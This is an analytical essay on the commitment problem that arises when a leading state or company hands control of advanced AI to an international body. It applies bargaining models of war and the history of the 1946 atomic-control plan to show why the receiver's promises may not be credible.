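# Why a body receiving control of advanced AI cannot credibly promise to protect the actor that handed it over

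## The handover, the promise and the motives for refusing

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable AI systems, and some researchers expect whoever stays ahead to gain a great deal of power over everyone else. As one remedy, they propose that the front-runner give up its position and put its AI under a wider authority. The front-runner would then depend on that authority's promise to treat it decently, but by the time the promise mattered, the authority would hold the power. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit every party fails because nobody could hold one of them to it later.

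Suppose other governments make an offer to the state with the best models and the largest data centres. The state would stop training frontier models on its own, hand over the weights of its existing ones (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), and let the staff of a new international body run its data centres. In return, the others promise that nobody will use the pooled AI against it and that it will receive 40 percent of the income and 40 percent of the votes. The state's advisers think this is better than continuing the race, but they worry about year three. By then the body has far better models than the ones it received, the state has no programme of its own, and the other members can outvote it 60 to 40. Even if they meant their promise when they signed, they could now vote to cut its share to 10 percent. The state could then protest or try to rebuild from years behind,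 which the treaty forbids and which the body could detect and stop.

The state in this example is the leader, meaning the state or company that is ahead in advanced AI and is asked to give up its advantage. The international body is the receiver. A handover transfers real control over AI models, computing power or development decisions. A duty to report test results or to consult before a release is not a handover, because the leader keeps everything it would need to reverse course.

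A credible promise is one that its maker will still have reason to keep, or be unable to break, when the time comes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a commitment as credible if adversaries believe that its maker will uphold it. In game theory, they believe this because upholding it would be rational at the relevant moment. This belief can be mistaken. A leader might trust a receiver that has every reason to cheat, or distrust one that has none and turn down a good deal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Germany had fewer alternatives to conflict because Russia could not credibly commit not to expand its influence.

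### Why anyone proposes a handover

The case for a handover usually starts with racing between developers. Developers with a rival close behind have reason to skimp on testing, and none of them can slow down alone without losing ground. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, tentatively favours a joint project by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought wants the project to have at least a short monopoly, because a developer without a close rival can slow down while AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. It thinks that even pauses of a few months at a time would be very valuable.

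A second worry is loss of control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rests on the view that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, before someone builds an AI far more capable than any human. It proposes halting development. The leader would also lose its lead under a halt, but nobody would hold the finished systems, so the leader would have to worry only about whoever enforces the halt.

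A single government in sole control of superintelligence could become a world dictatorship, and Forethought wants a project in which no one country ends up with that control. But an international project is also more centralised than regulated private companies, and Forethought lists the concentration and abuse of power among such a project's drawbacks.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than national programmes under agreed limits, though it might erode national sovereignty. Limits require inspectors to look inside data centres and tell permitted training from forbidden training. If one body holds the essential inputs, such as the most advanced chips, inspectors mostly need to check that nobody else has them. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found no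 clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This makes agreed limits look less likely, and probably a handover less likely still, because it requires more of the leading power. The three authors consider it too early to say whether a monopoly, verified limits or a non-proliferation regime is the most feasible.

No leader has yet handed over control of advanced AI. The heads of the leading American companies have asked for supervision instead. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a model's release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies. Amodei's proposal comes closest to a handover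 because it would take one important decision away from the company, but the company would keep its models and data centres. President Trump rejected international control of AI in September 2026 as a "globalist scheme" (CNA, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026). The pledge that AI executives signed at the White House a week later gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions (Görgen, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, 2026).

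### Who would receive control, and what they could do with it

How much a leader has to fear depends largely on who receives control. An international body, like the one in the example, does what its voting members decide, and a state or group of states could capture it and exclude the rest from its benefits. A leader considering such a body would therefore want to know which majorities are likely to form inside it, and would learn little from its charter.

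A coalition of former laggards is a harder case. Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that in September 2026 twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body for AI, while the United States stayed out. Those governments asked only for oversight. But if a similar group took control of American systems, its members would have spent years trailing the United States. They would gain directly from a larger share, and also from making sure the United States never regained its lead.

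When a company hands control to its own government, the government has the upper hand before any deal exists. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) uses this point to explain why a private company is the developer least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government starts with far more hard power, can watch what the company does, and can take it over by force or threaten to. A government can also restrict a company without taking it over. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest systems for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. A company therefore gives up less safety than a state does by signing a handover, because it had less to begin with, and for the same reason it has less to bargain with. It does have domestic courts, which a state facing an international body mostly lacks, but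 the government it sued would also have to carry out the judgment.

The mildest thing a receiver could do is redistribute, as when the members in the example cut the former leader's share from 40 percent to 10. They might not even have to break the treaty to do this. Forethought recommends making the first arrangement explicitly temporary and renegotiating it after a fixed number of years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. This is sensible because nobody today knows how to design a permanent government for a world with superintelligence. But the terms the former leader won in the first negotiation would have lapsed by the second, and it would have to bargain with whatever power it had left.

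A new majority might go further and punish the leader, by putting its officials or executives on trial for the risks they ran during the race or by billing the country for the damage. The receiver's members might want this even if it brought no material gain, out of anger or as a warning to anyone else who thinks of racing.

Exclusion means cutting the former leader off from the models, chips or trade. Forethought's plan includes exclusion as a way to enforce the agreement, denying all AI-related trade to countries that refuse to stop training frontier models. Someone has to decide which countries are in good standing, and exclusion would do the most harm to a country that had dismantled its own AI programme because the agreement required it.

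### Two promises that run in opposite directions

Most writing on AI and international security concerns a different promise, the one that a leader in AI makes to its rivals. Patell and Guest study the case in which the United States makes it. They worry that adversaries who expect the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so, might start a war to prevent it. They do not assume that AI can deliver such an advantage, because the fear of one could be enough to cause a war. They examine a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would credibly commit not to threaten the survival of other countries even if its AI made that easy.

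Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to making restraint credible. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a signal sent today has to remain convincing in a future where the sender is vastly stronger and penalties that look heavy now may seem trivial. Up-front sacrifices do not help much either, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one. It would make the same sacrifices to look harmless, then attack later. The second, the type shift problem, is that even if a government's intentions are benign today, its personnel will change, and the aims of those who stay may change too once overwhelming power is within reach. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States alone will get the new capabilities, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty.

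If the leader cannot convince its rivals that it will not abuse its power, it can hand that power to another body. Its rivals then no longer have to rely on its word, but the receiver gains the capacity for abuse. The former leader is now roughly where its rivals were, and needs a convincing promise from the receiver. The receiver faces both obstacles to making one. Its power grows at the moment of transfer and keeps growing as the AI improves, and its governing majority can change at any election in any large member state. The political scientist Robert Powell traced commitment problems to large and rapid shifts in power, and a handover is a shift of that kind that the parties cause deliberately.

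The problem is worse the more power the AI confers. Forethought argues that if AI progress becomes fast and sustained enough, and stays concentrated in one project, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Its board would decide what the systems obey, and the systems could disarm other militaries and stop anyone else from building a rival. The project might later give power back to other actors, "but that would be the project's choice". If progress is slower, the former leader still has an army and perhaps nuclear weapons, which the receiver has to take into account.

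Uncertainty makes it easier for the leader in AI to promise credibly not to harm its rivals, but it does less to help the receiver make a credible promise to the leader. Rivals of the United States may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to gain one, or that it would want to use that advantage against them. They may also expect to catch up, in which case the promise only has to last until they do. A leader considering a handover can be just as unsure about what AI can do and what the receiver will want. But it can hardly doubt that the receiver will gain control, because it is signing the agreement that transfers control. If that agreement gives the receiver a monopoly, it also rules out the leader catching up.

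A serious counterargument is that a receiver with many members would restrain itself. Forethought expects a coalition of democracies to be less prone to authoritarianism than a single democracy, because each member will fear the others and insist on checks and balances. That seems right about the danger of one member seizing the project, but it is less reassuring about a majority that agrees to mistreat one member. The former leader is the obvious target, because it has the largest share to take and a history of being ahead of everyone. Forethought also notes that a consortium of governments would have more hard power than a single government, could contain the whole semiconductor supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. A mistreated member would then have fewer outsiders to turn to for help.

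### Fear, greed and control

A leader may refuse a handover because it fears the receiver will break its promise, or for reasons unrelated to the promise. Suppose, for illustration, that staying ahead is worth 60 to the leader, after allowing for the dangers of the race, that the promised deal is worth 70 if the receiver keeps it, and that mistreatment would leave the leader with 10. If the receiver breaks its promise with probability *p*, the expected value of the handover is 70(1 − *p*) + 10*p*, which is more than 60 only when *p* is below one in six. A leader that refuses because it thinks betrayal is likelier than that has the fear motive. It would sign if somebody could enforce the promise perfectly, because *p* would then be zero and the deal would be worth more than staying ahead.

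Now suppose staying ahead is worth 90. The leader refuses even when *p* is zero, because a fair deal that is certain to hold is worth less to it than staying ahead. This is the greed motive, though "greed" implies no moral judgment here, since a government may want the extra 20 for its citizens' health care. Much of the 90 may be lock-in value, meaning what the leader can secure for itself by using its power, whatever the others do. Better guarantees would not change this leader's decision. A share worth more than 90 would, but the others may be unable to offer that much if the lead is very large.

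The control motive is a preference for making decisions oneself, independent of their results. Suppose the material value of staying ahead is again 60, and the leader places an additional value of 20 on governing its own AI. Staying ahead is then worth 80 to it, so it refuses a perfectly enforced offer of 70, which a leader moved only by greed would accept because it exceeds 60. A veto, or another right that leaves part of the decision with the leader, might change its mind without as large an offer.

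Actual leaders presumably have all three motives to some degree, but it is hard to infer the mixture from a refusal, because no existing guarantee is close to perfect and each motive is therefore currently a reason to refuse. Leaders' statements are not much better evidence, since fear of betrayal sounds more respectable than a wish to stay on top, which gives a greedy leader reason to claim fear. Opinion polls have the same problem. Fathom's *AI Governance*, on American attitudes, found that support for international coordination on AGI drops sharply once the question makes explicit that the United States would cede control. Fathom interprets this as a tension between the public's wish for safeguards and its wish for American leadership, which suggests greed or control. But a respondent who expected other countries to take advantage would give the same answer. To separate fear from the other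 two motives, a pollster would have to repeat the question with the same share on offer and a guarantee that respondents believed.

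## What formal models say about the promise

When one party stands in the way of a deal that would benefit everyone, economists' standard answer is that the others should pay it to step aside. If ending the race is worth more to other countries than the lead is worth to the leader, they could buy the lead and still come out ahead. This is an application of the Coase theorem, under which people with clear property rights and no obstacles to bargaining will agree on whatever produces the largest total gain, no matter who held the rights at the start.

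### Why nobody can buy the lead

Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argued that this reasoning fails when the parties are bargaining over political power. A contract needs an outsider, usually the state, that can force both parties to perform. If one party controls the state, there is no such outsider. A ruler who stays in power cannot make a binding promise to stop taking from the citizens. If the ruler instead steps down in return for a pension, the ruler cannot make the citizens pay it, having given up the power to enforce their promise.

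Acemoglu's model has one ruler and many citizens. In each period the citizens decide how much to invest, and the ruler then decides how much of their visible output to take. Because they have already invested, he takes all of it. The citizens foresee this and switch to less productive, hidden work that he cannot tax, which leaves him with only the income from natural resources. Both sides would gain if he gave up power and the citizens paid him slightly more than that income in every later period. If either side could bind itself to future payments, the economy would reach full output, and bargaining strength would affect only how it was divided. If neither can, and nobody's behaviour depends on past conduct, the only equilibrium is the one in which the ruler keeps power and the citizens do hidden work.

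The leader in AI resembles Acemoglu's ruler considering the pension. A company that had handed its models to its government would need that same government to enforce the terms, and a state that had handed its models to an international body could at best appeal to a tribunal with no force of its own. But Acemoglu's ruler keeps no power after stepping down, while a former leader in AI might keep an army or a chip industry. The amount of power transferred therefore matters, and a different model is more useful for analyzing it.

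### How much a receiver can credibly offer

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell worked out the most that a party about to become strong can credibly promise to one about to become weak. He wrote about states on the brink of war, but his argument applies to a handover of AI control with little change.

Suppose AI yields a total benefit of 1 in every period, which the parties can divide as they like. A benefit one period away is worth *d* times as much as the same benefit today, where *d*, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The whole stream is worth *B* = 1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*).

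Each side can also use its power to secure its lock-in value. This destroys part of the benefit through war, sabotage or a reckless race, so a peaceful division could always leave both sides better off. *M* is the receiver's lock-in value after the handover.

In the current period, the receiver can give the leader the entire benefit, which is 1. From the next period on, the remaining stream is again worth *B*, but the receiver will by then be able to take *M* for itself and will not accept less. That leaves at most *B* − *M* for the former leader, which is worth *d*(*B* − *M*) today, and the leader has no reason to believe a promise of more. The best credible offer is therefore 1 + *d*(*B* − *M*), and a leader who can lock in more than this will refuse it.

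To see how restrictive this is, take *d* = 0.9, so that *B* = 10. Assume that the leader can secure 6 by staying ahead and the others can secure nothing, so that refusing the deal wastes 4. (These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real ones.)

| Receiver's lock-in value after the handover (*M*) | Best credible offer to the leader | Response of a leader who can secure 6 alone |
|---|---|---|
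| 2 | 8.2 | accepts |
| 4 | 6.4 | accepts |
| 4.44 | 6.0 | indifferent |
| 6 | 4.6 | refuses |
| 9 | 1.9 | refuses |
| 10 | 1.0 | refuses |

If *M* is 9, the best credible offer is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the leader turns it down even though refusing wastes 4. The receiver would have willingly given the leader 6 or 7, since it gets nothing if the leader refuses. With an enforceable contract, both would have accepted any division that gave the leader more than 6 and less than 10. Without one, the deal works only if *M* is at most about 4.44. The refusal here comes only from the fear motive. Powell assumes that everyone knows everything relevant about everyone else, so the refusal doesn't depend on misjudgment, and the receiver need not bear the leader any ill will.

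The cutoff of 4.44 is hard to meet. If control of the pooled AI guaranteed that the receiver would win any confrontation, its lock-in value *M* would be 10 minus whatever the confrontation destroyed. *M* would then stay below the cutoff only if the confrontation destroyed more than half of what there was to take. A decisive strategic advantage would push *M* close to 10, and the leader could then count on little more than the first period's benefit. Patell and Guest thought that the opposite promise, from a leader to its rivals, might still be feasible in this case with significant policy effort and technical breakthroughs.

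The limit on *M* also depends on how much the leader values staying ahead. If staying ahead were worth 8 to it instead of 6, the race would waste only 2, and *M* could be no higher than about 2.2. A less wasteful race leaves less to gain from ending it, so the receiver can hold less power before its promise fails. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period exceeds the surplus that a peaceful deal would save. In the example with *M* = 9, the discounted shift is 8.1 and the surplus is 4.

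Part of the difficulty is that the receiver cannot pay more than 1 up front. Powell's later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, mentions capital markets and outside aid as possible remedies. If the receiver could borrow 4.1 against its future income and pay it immediately, the leader would get the 6 it needs. But a receiver strong enough to cancel the former leader's share of the income may also be strong enough to confiscate the payment.

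A slower shift in power would also help. If the leader collected the full benefit of 1 for nine periods while its power declined, it would receive about 6.1 in present value, enough to make up for losing everything afterwards. Eight periods would bring only 5.7, which is too little. So the leader needs to know how much benefit it will receive before it loses its power. The receiver can copy model weights quickly, so the leader would have little time to collect benefits during that part of a handover. Moving chip production from one country to another would take much longer.

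Powell found the same condition in existing models of coups, long civil wars and preventive wars. In the later survey, he concedes that a shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus may look implausible, because a side that is losing power can usually offset some of the loss by spending more on arms. He leaves open how important the mechanism is in practice. This doubt seems weaker for a handover, where the parties shift power deliberately and may forbid the leader to rebuild. The more serious uncertainty is whether control of advanced AI would give anyone a lock-in value near 9.

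### Handing over in steps

If one large transfer is too dangerous, the parties could try many small ones, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, analysed a case of this kind. Two states divide a territory in each period. One proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. A war is costly and eliminates the loser. The division they reach in one period determines each side's chance of winning a war in the next, so every concession makes the next demand harder to resist. One might therefore expect the conceding side to fight at once.

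Fearon proved that the two states do not go to war, as long as the odds of winning change smoothly with territory. The proposing state can always find a demand so small that the defender does no better by fighting than by giving in, and it has no reason to demand more, because a war would harm it too. It therefore makes a long series of small demands, which strategists call salami tactics. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, *d* is again 0.9, and a war does the defender harm equal to one period's full benefit. The proposing state then takes 1 percent of the territory per period, and a defender that starts with half has none left after about 50 periods.

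This outcome is peaceful but gives the defender very little protection. The defender accepts each slice because fighting would be no better, and the proposer keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. For a leader in AI, small steps can prevent the breakdown in Powell's model, but the leader can still lose everything unless the steps stop at some point.

In Fearon's model, whether the transfers stop depends on how sharply the odds respond to a transfer near an even split. If the response is weak, the division settles into a rough balance from almost any starting point. If it is strong, there is a tipping point, and the side below it loses nearly everything. With *d* = 0.9 and odds that move half a percentage point for each point of territory, the distance from the balance shrinks by about 9 percent per period. If the odds move two points instead, the distance from the tipping point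 grows by about 5 percent per period. Fearon showed that similar results hold under almost any bargaining procedure in which both sides can choose to fight in each period, provided the division keeps moving in one direction.

A leader in AI starts above any such tipping point, so the first few transfers might do it no harm, but it has to worry about the one that takes it below. A small shift in computing power or models may well become a large shift in strength, because whoever has somewhat better systems can use them to build the next generation faster. If progress depends more on scarce chips and slow construction, the shift in strength would be smaller and a stable division more likely.

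Making concessions in steps can also fail outright. In Fearon's example, two states have capitals at opposite ends of a territory with a river halfway between them, and whichever state gains land on the far bank is certain to win a war. The state that wants more land would gladly promise to take one field across the river and stop there, but it could not be held to this, so the other state may fight rather than give up the field. The same happens when concessions come only in fixed units. A state that cares enough about the future will refuse to give up even the smallest unit, because it would permanently lose bargaining power.

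In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell showed that this depends partly on how the model treats losses from fighting and on who makes the offers. If war destroys a fixed share of all future benefits, and the side that is content with the current division makes the offers, a small jump does not cause a war. If that share is a fifth, the jump has to move the odds by at least 25 percentage points to cause one.

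The parties could transfer data centres one by one, each shifting the balance of power a little. But they could not transfer the best model gradually, because the receiver either has a working copy or does not. The leader could leave the weights until last, but this would delay the sudden shift in power without making it smaller.

### When the decision makers change

So far the receiver has been a single actor with constant aims that breaks its promise because new power gives it new incentives. Powell's survey distinguishes this from a promise that fails because new people take over. It discusses governments that forgo investments because a successor with other preferences will decide how to use the proceeds, even when the investments don't affect who wins the next election. The survey quotes the principle that "no Congress can commit a future Congress". An international body has the same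 problem whenever its members elect new governments, form a different majority or admit new members.

Suppose every founding member sincerely intends to honour the deal indefinitely and would do so, but in each period there is a 10 percent chance that a hostile majority takes over and cuts the former leader off for good. With *d* = 0.9, even the entire benefit of 1 per period is then worth only 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3, to the leader. That is less than the 6 it can get by staying ahead, so no share of the benefit makes the deal acceptable. The chance of a hostile takeover would have to be below about 7 percent per period, and just below that level the leader would still need nearly the whole benefit. The receiver's incentives never change while the founders are in charge, so evidence of their good faith would not help the leader judge the risk of a takeover.

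Majority voting can make the swings abrupt. Powell points out that where a bare majority brings great advantages, a few seats can shift a lot of power. In the body from the opening example, the former leader holds 40 of 100 votes, so a hostile majority needs 51 of the other 60. One ally with ten votes is enough to block it. If that ally changes sides after an election, the former leader can be outvoted even though the treaty, the technology and its own voting share haven't changed. Admitting new members with another 40 votes would have a similar effect, since the former leader would hold less than 30 percent.

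A majority may show restraint if it expects to be in the minority later. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, discusses a model by Rui de Figueiredo in which two parties alternate in office and each can repeal the other's policies. Suppose that a party receives 1 per period when only its own policy is in force and 0.7 when both are. If each party governs half the time, constant repeal gives each an average of 0.5, so both prefer to leave the other's policies in place, and the threat of retaliation deters each from repealing them. If one party governs only a tenth of the time, the stronger party averages 0.9 by repealing everything, which is more than the 0.7 it would get through restraint, and the weaker party is rarely in office to retaliate.

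Former leaders would be safer if coalitions in the body rotated and every member was sometimes on the losing side. They would be at risk if the former laggards, who would all gain from a larger share, formed a lasting bloc, which seems more likely, at least in the early years.

There is some evidence that politicians act on such worries. In de Figueiredo's model, the weak party rarely governs, and when it does, it fixes its policies in rigid rules even though flexible ones would work better. Powell describes two studies of American states that fit the model. In one, legislatures gave governors a line-item veto, the power to strike single items from a budget, in circumstances where this would protect the current majority's policies from the next one. In the other, Democrats were more likely to impose binding procedures on state agencies when they expected to lose control soon. Powell considers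 this the strongest statistical evidence for the mechanism, but of limited relevance where institutions are weak. An international AI body might lack the kind of courts that uphold such rules against a new majority in American states.

A handover could also fail because of a commitment problem within the leading country. Powell (2006) models a state whose governing faction rejects a settlement that would benefit the country, because fighting and winning improves its chances of staying in office. The opposition would gain enough from peace to compensate the government, but it cannot credibly promise that it will do so once in power. A government that expected voters to punish it for giving up the country's lead in AI could refuse a handover for the same reason, even if the receiver's promise was credible.

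### Bargaining over power itself

Most bargaining models of war take the shift in power as given. Fearon's is an exception, but its parties can shift power only by transferring the territory they both want. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objected that states can also negotiate over power directly. If a state's future strength frightens its neighbour, it can give up some of that strength now by scrapping ships, pulling troops back from a border or cancelling a weapons programme. Chadefaux added such transfers to a two-period bargaining model and proved that war never occurs in this model, however large or fast the original shift would have been.

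In the handover example, the parties could transfer only enough control to bring *M* to 4 instead of 9. The receiver could then credibly offer 6.4, and the former leader would keep the rest of the control. If a partial transfer is possible, the commitment problem limits the size of the handover but does not rule it out.

Chadefaux collected historical cases to show that states do bargain in this way. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States destroyed older battleships and some it was still building, to calm a naval rivalry with Britain and Japan. In 1951, France and Germany placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority so that neither could rearm unnoticed. A less encouraging case dates from 30 July 1914, when the French prime minister ordered troops back 10 kilometres from the German border. A general later reversed the order, and France and Germany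 were at war within days. Even in the successful cases, it is hard to know whether the states would otherwise have fought. Chadefaux suspects that the list understates how often such bargains work, because states may quietly refrain from building up forces that would alarm others. That may be true, but the claim is hard to test because quiet restraint is hard to observe.

The proof assumes that power can be divided and that its sources can be transferred, and an AI handover may not meet these conditions. Chadefaux gives a country's first nuclear weapon as an example of indivisible power. If power over AI were also indivisible, the receiver would have to choose between a concession too small to reassure the leader and one so large that the receiver would have to fear the leader. Experience, morale and technical knowledge cannot be transferred, but Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it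 seems because they mostly multiply the value of material assets. On that view, a former leader's engineers would give it little protection without chips, and a treaty could still set the balance of power by dividing the chips.

The basic model also assumes that the things people want are separate from the things that make them powerful. With AI they overlap heavily, because the same data centre can run medical research or cyberattacks. When Chadefaux dropped the assumption, war became possible again if the two sides valued the future differently. The worst combination is a patient side that is losing power and an impatient side that is gaining it. The declining side demands a lot now to make up for its later weakness, and the rising side will not concede that much. A receiver whose member governments look only as far as their next election might be impatient. Chadefaux guesses that autocracies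 are more patient than democracies, which would make a declining autocracy and a rising democracy the most dangerous pair, but notes that discount rates are hard to observe.

In a version of the model with three states, one must weaken itself to reassure a declining neighbour, but this also weakens it against the third. If it becomes weak enough against the third, it prefers to fight the neighbour instead of reassuring it. An international AI body would face the same choice if a major power stayed outside. Anything that made the body harmless to the former leader, such as leaving half of the computing power with that country, might also make it less able to deal with the outside power.

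Finally, retained power costs money. Powell (2006) shows that a state may prefer war to peace if guarding the peace is expensive enough. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote that an endless effort to stay ahead of the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. In the handover example, if the former leader and the receiver together spent 0.4 per period guarding against each other, the total would be 4, as much as the race wastes.

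Chadefaux's objection succeeds if some transfer would be large enough to end the race but too small to let the receiver dominate the former leader. Whether such a transfer exists depends on the technology. Many ways of dividing control might work if a few months' lead in AI brings only a moderate advantage. But if that lead brings overwhelming power, either the receiver holds it and can dominate the former leader, or the former leader keeps it and the race has not ended.

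### What a good reputation is worth

A receiver might also keep its promise because it wants to protect its reputation. Acemoglu worked out when this is enough to replace an enforceable contract. Suppose the citizens invest as long as the ruler taxes moderately, but switch permanently to hidden production if he ever takes everything. The ruler must then choose between one large haul and a steady income. He keeps the bargain if 1 − *d* is at most the gain per period from open production over hidden production, where *d* is the value he places on next period's income relative to this period's. If *d* is 0.9 and that gain is 0.25, the condition holds easily, since 0.1 is less than 0.25. But it fails if the ruler has more than about a one-in-six chance of losing office in each period, because the later income would then go to somebody else. Some cooperation may survive beyond that point, with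 less investment.

Acemoglu also found that the threat of replacement can give a ruler more reason to keep a bargain, if citizens can easily try to oust him for breaking it and have a good chance of succeeding. Voters in an international body's member states could in principle play this role, but they would usually replace their governments over prices or domestic scandals, and rarely over the treatment of a foreign country that used to lead in AI. Turnover for such unrelated reasons shortens the time horizon of whoever is in charge without deterring a breach.

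The ruler restrains himself because the citizens' investment is worth more to him than anything he can take at once. A receiver that already has the weights, the data centres and the staff may need nothing further from the former leader. Powell (2004) proved that when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, every equilibrium is wasteful, even those in which the parties threaten each other with elaborate punishments. This is because *M* is the amount the receiver can secure even if the other side responds as harshly as it can. The receiver's reputation with the former leader therefore helps only if the former leader can still lower *M*, for example by withholding chips that the receiver cannot get elsewhere.

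Later partners could also lower the receiver's gain from taking everything. Suppose the receiver hopes to bring in a second AI power, which would stay away if it saw the first leader mistreated. If losing that deal would lower the receiver's payoff by 5, its gain from taking everything falls from 9 to 4, and its promise to the first leader becomes credible. This requires that the second power can observe how the first leader is treated and expects similar treatment. But the members could present their action as a penalty for the risks the first leader ran during the race, and a country that had been more careful might not feel threatened.

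The effect of reputation also weakens as the body grows. When the last major AI power joins, the body has no later applicants to reassure by treating it well. If that country expects to be mistreated for this reason, it may refuse to join however well the body has treated the others. The body then has less to gain from treating the second-to-last entrant well, and that entrant can work this out before it signs. Reputation is more dependable when there is no foreseeable last interaction, for instance because the body has to return to its members every few years for new chips, money or engineers. A body with a complete monopoly over advanced AI would have the fewest such needs.

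## Two American offers to share a lead

The United States has twice offered to put a technology under an international body while it was well ahead in that technology. In 1946 it proposed that a new authority own the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, but the plan failed before any authority existed. In 1964 it founded the satellite organisation Intelsat with its allies, and in 1973 it accepted terms that ended its majority there. In the bargaining models, a leader that hands over control can rely on little but the receiver's promise. American officials worked hard to avoid that position in 1946, and the Intelsat agreements never put the United States in it.

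### What the Atomic Development Authority would have owned

In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee chaired by Under Secretary Dean Acheson to prepare for talks on atomic energy at the United Nations. The committee gave the work to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, rejected a treaty in which countries would only promise not to build bombs and allow inspections. They wanted an international body to own whatever a bomb-maker would need. The plan is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after the two chairmen.

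The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. It would do all the mining, run the refineries and hold the stockpiles. It would build and operate the reactors and separation plants that make bomb material, so the United States would have to give up its plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge. The Authority would study atomic explosives itself so that it would be the first to know of any new route to a bomb. Countries and companies could still run research reactors, make isotopes and eventually generate power under licence. They would do this with uranium or plutonium leased from the Authority, which would first have "denatured" it, or treated it to make it unsuitable for bombs.

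Ownership by the Authority was supposed to make cheating easy to spot. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out what its owner intends. Emery-Xu and colleagues make the same argument for an international monopoly on advanced AI.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report assumed that the Authority could not defend its plants against the country they stood in, and described any United Nations guard as little more than a token. It proposed that the charter include a plan for spreading plants and stockpiles among the major powers, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones within their own borders. Each major power would also be left with some plants and material if the Authority or the whole United Nations collapsed. The report estimated that a country that seized the plants on its territory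 would need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war, and the others could use that time to prepare.

In Powell's terms, this design keeps the receiver's lock-in value *M* low. The Authority would have formally owned the world's atomic industry, but it had no army and its plants were scattered among states that did, so it could have taken very little from the United States by force. The Americans would have relied on a balance among the host countries instead of the Authority's good intentions. That balance depended on seized plants taking a long time to benefit whoever seized them. A government that seized an AI data centre with working models inside could use them at once, so spreading data centres around the world would give the other members much less time to respond.

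The plan also addressed the opposite promise, which a leader makes to its rivals. The consultants acknowledged that with all the plants in the United States, other countries had no security except America's peaceful purposes or secret bomb programmes of their own. Building equivalent plants abroad would give them firmer security. The United States would get its own safety after the handover from the same step that ended its advantage.

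### The order of the steps

Acheson's committee expected the transfer to begin with raw materials, continue with the production plants and end with explosives. Information would follow in a similar order. Other governments would first learn enough theory to judge the plan. The Authority would receive most of the remaining science once it was established, the industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb only at the last stage. In its letter accompanying the report by Barnard and colleagues, the committee estimated that the first disclosure might shorten a rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. It doubted that any country apart from Britain and Canada could build a bomb within five years.

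The plan required the United States to stop making bombs at some stage, but not necessarily when the Authority began operating. The committee left the date to the American government.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also considered what would happen if the scheme broke down halfway. It noted that American plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition, which would leave the country "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This partly answers the worry in Fearon's model that small concessions can carry a state past a tipping point. The United States would give up legal ownership early but keep at least some physical possession, so it could reverse most of the steps.

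The same order looked much worse to the Soviet Union. It would have had to open its territory to foreign geologists and give up control of its uranium at the start, while the United States still had bombs and could make more. The consultants saw that the order might decide whether other countries accepted the plan. But they thought it would not affect whether the plan worked once accepted, so they left it to the negotiators. It was one of the issues the negotiators could not settle.

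President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier and adviser to earlier presidents, as negotiator. Baruch presented his version of the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority, its ownership of dangerous plants, the geographical spread and the stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the countries had agreed on a system of control, got it working effectively and set up punishments for violators.

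Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto those punishments. Baruch's main addition was to remove this protection from any country that broke its promise not to develop or use atomic weapons. The rule would have applied to the United States too. If the plan had reached its final stage, the Americans would have had neither bombs nor a veto against penalties, which is close to the position that a leader in AI would fear.

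Baruch said that a country giving up "winning weapons" needed "more than words to reassure it". He asked for reassurance against other countries that might cheat, with atomic bombs or with biological weapons and gas, but he did not ask for any against the Authority.

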